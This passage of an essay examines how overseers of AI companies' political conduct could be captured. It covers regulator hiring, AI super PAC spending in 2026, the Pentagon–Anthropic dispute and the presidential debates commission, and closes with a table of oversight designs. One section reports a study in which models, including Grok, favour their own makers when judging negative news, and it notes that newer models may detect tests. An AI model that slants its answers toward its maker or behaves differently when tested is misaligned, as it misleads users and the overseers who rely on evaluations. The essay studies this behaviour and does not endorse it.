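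The prospect of a job can also quietly influence an overseer. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2020) argues that a company may prefer offering regulators jobs to bribing them, because everyone can see that the company rewards its friends. The company and the regulator need no explicit agreement, so there may be nothing to report and protecting whistleblowers doesn't help. The evidence for this theory is mixed, and Agrell and Gautier cite earlier research that gave it only weak support. Still, someone who has spent a year studying how OpenAI grades political answers is an obvious hire for OpenAI or Anthropic.

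Regulators may also start to see the world as the industry does. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, call this *cultural capture*. It happens when officials trust people they resemble, know socially or look up to. The study interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies gain influence. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 13 direct advocacy such as lobbying, 10 influence over academics, and seven officials' deference to people of high status. These counts show which methods worried a small group of experts, but they don't measure how often each method works.

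Wei and colleagues don't regard all industry influence as capture. Regulators need technical knowledge, and the companies have much of it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that this dependence is especially risky in AI because the technology changes fast, regulators know less about it than the companies do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

### What an accusation of capture has to show

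People accuse regulators of capture far more often than they prove it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) say that to prove it, an accuser should define the public interest in terms that others can challenge and show that policy moved away from it towards a special interest. The accuser must also show that the special interest intended this change and did enough to cause a good part of it.

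A company's benefit from a rule doesn't prove that it controls the overseer, since almost any rule benefits someone. Carpenter and Moss compare a suspicious circumstance to a bitter argument between a father and son shortly before the father's murder. The police would have reason to look into the argument, but it wouldn't be enough to convict the son.

Meta funds its Oversight Board, so it is reasonable to ask whether the company has taken control of it. Proving this would require showing that the Board's rulings had shifted in Meta's favour and that Meta had caused the shift. The Board's public criticism of Meta's rule changes in 2025 is evidence against this. The evidence that the president has used the broadcasting regulator for his own purposes is much stronger, because a judge found that ABC would probably prove retaliation in the dispute over its licences.

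Carpenter and Moss also distinguish *weak capture*, which makes oversight less useful, from *strong capture*, which leaves the public worse off than if the overseer didn't exist. They suspect that weak capture is very common and strong capture much rarer. If an overseer is too lenient with OpenAI, giving it better rules may therefore be wiser than closing it.

### The companies' money in the 2026 elections

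AI companies and their executives have a direct interest in who wins elections, because the winners will write the laws on AI. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that supports industry-friendly candidates, started in August 2025 with $100 million and a plan to back both Democrats and Republicans, according to Fortune (2025). *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the group's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who promote them.

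NOTUS lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the AI super PAC's main donors. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that the firm's two founders gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reports that they had given another $25 million by April. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. These gifts were personal and did not come from OpenAI.

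Anthropic has backed the other side of the regulation debate. It gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI safety rules and has ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). A spokesman said the money could pay only for educating the public about AI policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million of his own. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker of election filings, lists two Meta committees that together held $65 million but were dormant as of June.

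The two rival AI super PAC networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. He lost in June. These figures come from an analysis by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes their change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. Most of the Republicans they backed lost in November, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

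The campaign money creates an appearance of bias whether or not it wins elections. A voter in Bores's district might have asked ChatGPT about him while OpenAI's president was helping fund the campaign against him. Nothing suggests that OpenAI slanted ChatGPT's answers, but the voter would have had no way to check.

The usual tests of political bias wouldn't have settled the matter either. They compare how a model treats Democrats and Republicans, and every candidate in that primary was a Democrat. Leading the Future's donors care whether a candidate wants to regulate AI, and both parties have candidates who do. A model slightly unfair to all such candidates could still get a perfect score for treating the parties equally. To detect this unfairness, testers would need pairs of requests about candidates who differ only in their views on AI.

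OpenAI also wants candidates to adopt its policy proposals. *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, published a list of AI policies in January for candidates of both parties. Companies in many industries do this, but OpenAI also decides what campaign work ChatGPT will do for those candidates. A candidate who rejects its proposals and then loses an account will naturally wonder whether the two are connected.

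### Models that go easy on their makers

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, found that some models favour the companies that made them. In the study, released in September, they gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They asked about the stories in 25 ways, such as whether an article was correct or how it reflected on the company's chief executive. AI judges then scored how favourable each answer was, without being told which model had written it.

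The researchers compared how each company's models treated stories about their own maker with how they treated stories about the others. They adjusted for the fact that some models are kinder to everyone and some stories are more damaging. A score of 1 would mean complete favouritism towards the model's own maker, and 0 would mean none:

| Company | Favouritism towards itself | 95% confidence interval |
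|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

In one case, the researchers showed Grok an article about its tendency to consult Elon Musk's posts and asked how they should change their dealings with xAI. Grok replied "No changes needed" and counted xAI's quick response in the company's favour.

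Finke and Casper can't tell why this happens. A company might train its model to protect the company's reputation, or the model might pick up a friendly attitude toward the company from text that employees wrote, or develop the tendency by itself. Anthropic instructs Claude to be even-handed on political subjects but also to be cautious about harming Anthropic's reputation, and these instructions may conflict.

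The newest models showed the least favouritism at all four companies where the effect was clear. Favouritism may really have declined, or newer models may be better at detecting tests. The study also included few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The stories were about companies rather than parties, so none of this is partisan bias. But it weakens any promise that a chatbot has no interests of its own, and ordinary users couldn't have discovered it, because revealing it took thousands of answers. It also gives overseers a reason to hide a model's identity from the AI judges that grade its political answers. The judges in this study showed no bias toward their own makers, as one would expect if they couldn't identify whose model wrote each answer.

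### The governing party as customer and opponent

A company that decides which campaigns may use its AI oversees political speech, and the party in government can try to take control of the company. The most obvious way to do so is through government spending, such as the Defense Department's contracts with four AI companies, worth up to $200 million each. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies a year of their chatbots for $1, presumably hoping for larger sales later.

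The buying condition also applies in this direction. If softening a chatbot's answers about the president would cost a company $10 million in lost business but protect a $200 million contract, a company that cared only about profit would soften them even if no official asked.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how far a government might go to pressure an AI company. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on the freedom to use it for any lawful purpose. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose the military to sabotage by an adversary. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

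Anthropic sued, and in March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's actions. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate version of the risk label while it considered that case.

The Pentagon reasonably argued that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. It could have acted on that argument by buying from another company. The risk label went further by also threatening Anthropic's business with other military contractors.

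This dispute was not about campaigns, but a government could use the same methods against a company whose election rules it disliked. It could also count on rivals to step in, as OpenAI did, which makes it harder for any one company to resist.

A company can look as if it has given in to political pressure even when it has resisted. Anthropic published its test of political even-handedness in November 2025, after the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused it of pushing liberal ideology and attempting "regulatory capture". *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* (Roytburg, 2025) describes the pressure on the company at the time. Fortune, which published the article, first misreported when and why Anthropic began training Claude to be even-handed, an error it later corrected and one that voters could also make. The training began in early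 2024, before Trump returned to office.

### Two parties against everyone else

If Republicans and Democrats have equal power over an overseer, neither can use it against the other, but they can still use it together against smaller parties and independents. The best-known example is the Commission on Presidential Debates, a private nonprofit that organised the general-election presidential debates from 1988 to 2020.

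The chairmen of the two national parties, Paul Kirk and Frank Fahrenkopf, founded the commission in 1987. Kirk said at the time that he personally thought it should exclude third-party candidates. The League of Women Voters, a civic group that had run the debates since 1976, withdrew in October 1988 after the two campaigns handed it a joint agreement that gave them control over details such as the choice of questioners. The League said it would not help to "perpetrate a fraud on the American voter", and the commission took over the debates.

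In 1992 both main campaigns agreed to include Ross Perot, a billionaire independent, in the debates. He was polling below 10% shortly beforehand and went on to win 19% of the vote. Four years later the Republican campaign wanted him out, and the commission excluded him, saying he had no realistic chance of winning. From 2000 it required candidates to average 15% in five national polls. No outsider ever met that standard, and Perot wouldn't have met it in 1992.

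The commission's defenders have a good case too. Voters may learn more from a debate between the two candidates with a realistic chance of winning, and a threshold announced in advance is fairer than case-by-case decisions. The League had also used 15% in 1980, when it left the independent John Anderson out of the final debate. The threshold alone therefore doesn't prove capture. The founders' party posts, Kirk's remark and the different treatment of Perot in his two campaigns are better evidence. Together they suggest weak capture, in which the debates were useful to voters but held on terms that suited the two parties.

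In 2024 Joe Biden and Donald Trump bypassed the Commission on Presidential Debates and agreed to debates on CNN and ABC. CNN kept the commission's 15% polling threshold, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. didn't qualify. The two parties could abandon the overseer when it no longer suited them, and its decline didn't help outside candidates.

Laffont and Tirole's model helps explain how rivals can press a regulator for the same thing. In one version, a polluting company and its environmentalist neighbours both try to influence the regulatory agency. The company profits if the legislature doesn't know its true costs. The neighbours benefit too, because a legislature that doesn't know those costs orders less production, which means less pollution. Although the two groups want opposite things, both gain when the agency hides what it knows, so their pressures add up instead of cancelling out.

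A cross-party panel on AI could make a similar mistake without anyone conspiring. Its Republican and Democratic members would check carefully whether ChatGPT was fair to both parties' candidates, but they would have little reason to ask why most of its answers about races for governor left out a candidate. The simplest safeguard is to require tests of how a model treats every candidate on the ballot and to reserve some seats on the panel for people who belong to neither party.

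### How each design could fail

The table applies these ideas to the company's own discretion, the designs for independent oversight and an ordinary government regulator. The ratings are judgements based on how much someone could gain by controlling the overseer, how easily they could reward or threaten it, and how likely outsiders would be to notice.

| Design | Who could capture it, and how | Warning sign | Safeguard | Cost of the safeguard | Risk |
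|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own discretion | The owner, by giving orders; the governing party, through contracts | Answers change after an endorsement or a contract | Regular outside tests | Companies may train models to pass | High |
| Published rules and change log | The company, by keeping its real rules in internal guides | Decisions that the public rules don't explain | Log the internal guides too | Rule-breakers learn where the gaps are | Low |
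| Freeze before an election | The company, by calling a convenient change urgent | Exceptions that mostly help one side | An outsider approves exceptions | Slower correction of errors | Low |
| Appeals | The company, by choosing the reviewers | Reviewers who rule against it lose work | Assign reviewers by lot | Some will know less about AI | Medium |
| Wall between policy staff and lobbyists | The company's lobbyists, through a shared boss | Lobbyists appear in enforcement files | Outside audits of internal messages | Staff put less in writing | High |
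| Appointed board | The company, through future funding and control of information | Milder rulings as renewal approaches | Irrevocable funding and single fixed terms | A poor board is hard to replace | Medium |
| Cross-party panel | Both large parties, by ignoring outsiders | No tests of minor candidates | Seats for independents | Agreement takes longer | Medium |
| EU-style audits and researcher access | The company, as the auditor's client | Auditors rarely find serious problems | A regulator picks the auditor | More power for the government | Medium |
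| Commission with an even party split | Either party, by causing ties or leaving seats empty | Ties in the most important cases | Publish the evidence after every tie | Accusations become public without a verdict | Medium |
| Government regulator, state or federal | The governing party, through appointments; rival industries, by lobbying | It investigates only the party's critics | Joint action with a regulator from the other party | Valid cases may stall | High |

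The change log and the freeze get low ratings for capture risk partly because they give an overseer so little power that capturing the overseer would hardly be worthwhile. The wall gets a high rating because the chief executive is in charge of the people on both sides of it.

A government regulator could also fall under the influence of industries that compete with AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists media companies, lawyers and schools among the groups whose interests AI threatens. A newspaper chain losing readers to chatbots, for example, might support strict limits on what chatbots can tell voters about politics.

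An overseer of AI companies could publish a list of every meeting it has with a company, party or official, along with its reviewers' previous and next employers. This safeguard is inexpensive and would suit almost every design. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper from the Dublin research lab AIAL, cites a precedent in campaigns against the tobacco industry, which called for binding rules on contacts between government and industry. Publishing the list would discourage some honest conversations, but it would give outsiders some of the evidence that Carpenter and Moss ask for.

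Protecting an overseer from control by one group can make it easier for another to control. Public funding frees it from dependence on the company but makes it depend on the party that controls the budget. Splitting its seats between Democrats and Republicans limits the governing party's control but leaves smaller parties unrepresented. Adding independents helps, but someone has to choose them, and both parties will want to influence that choice.
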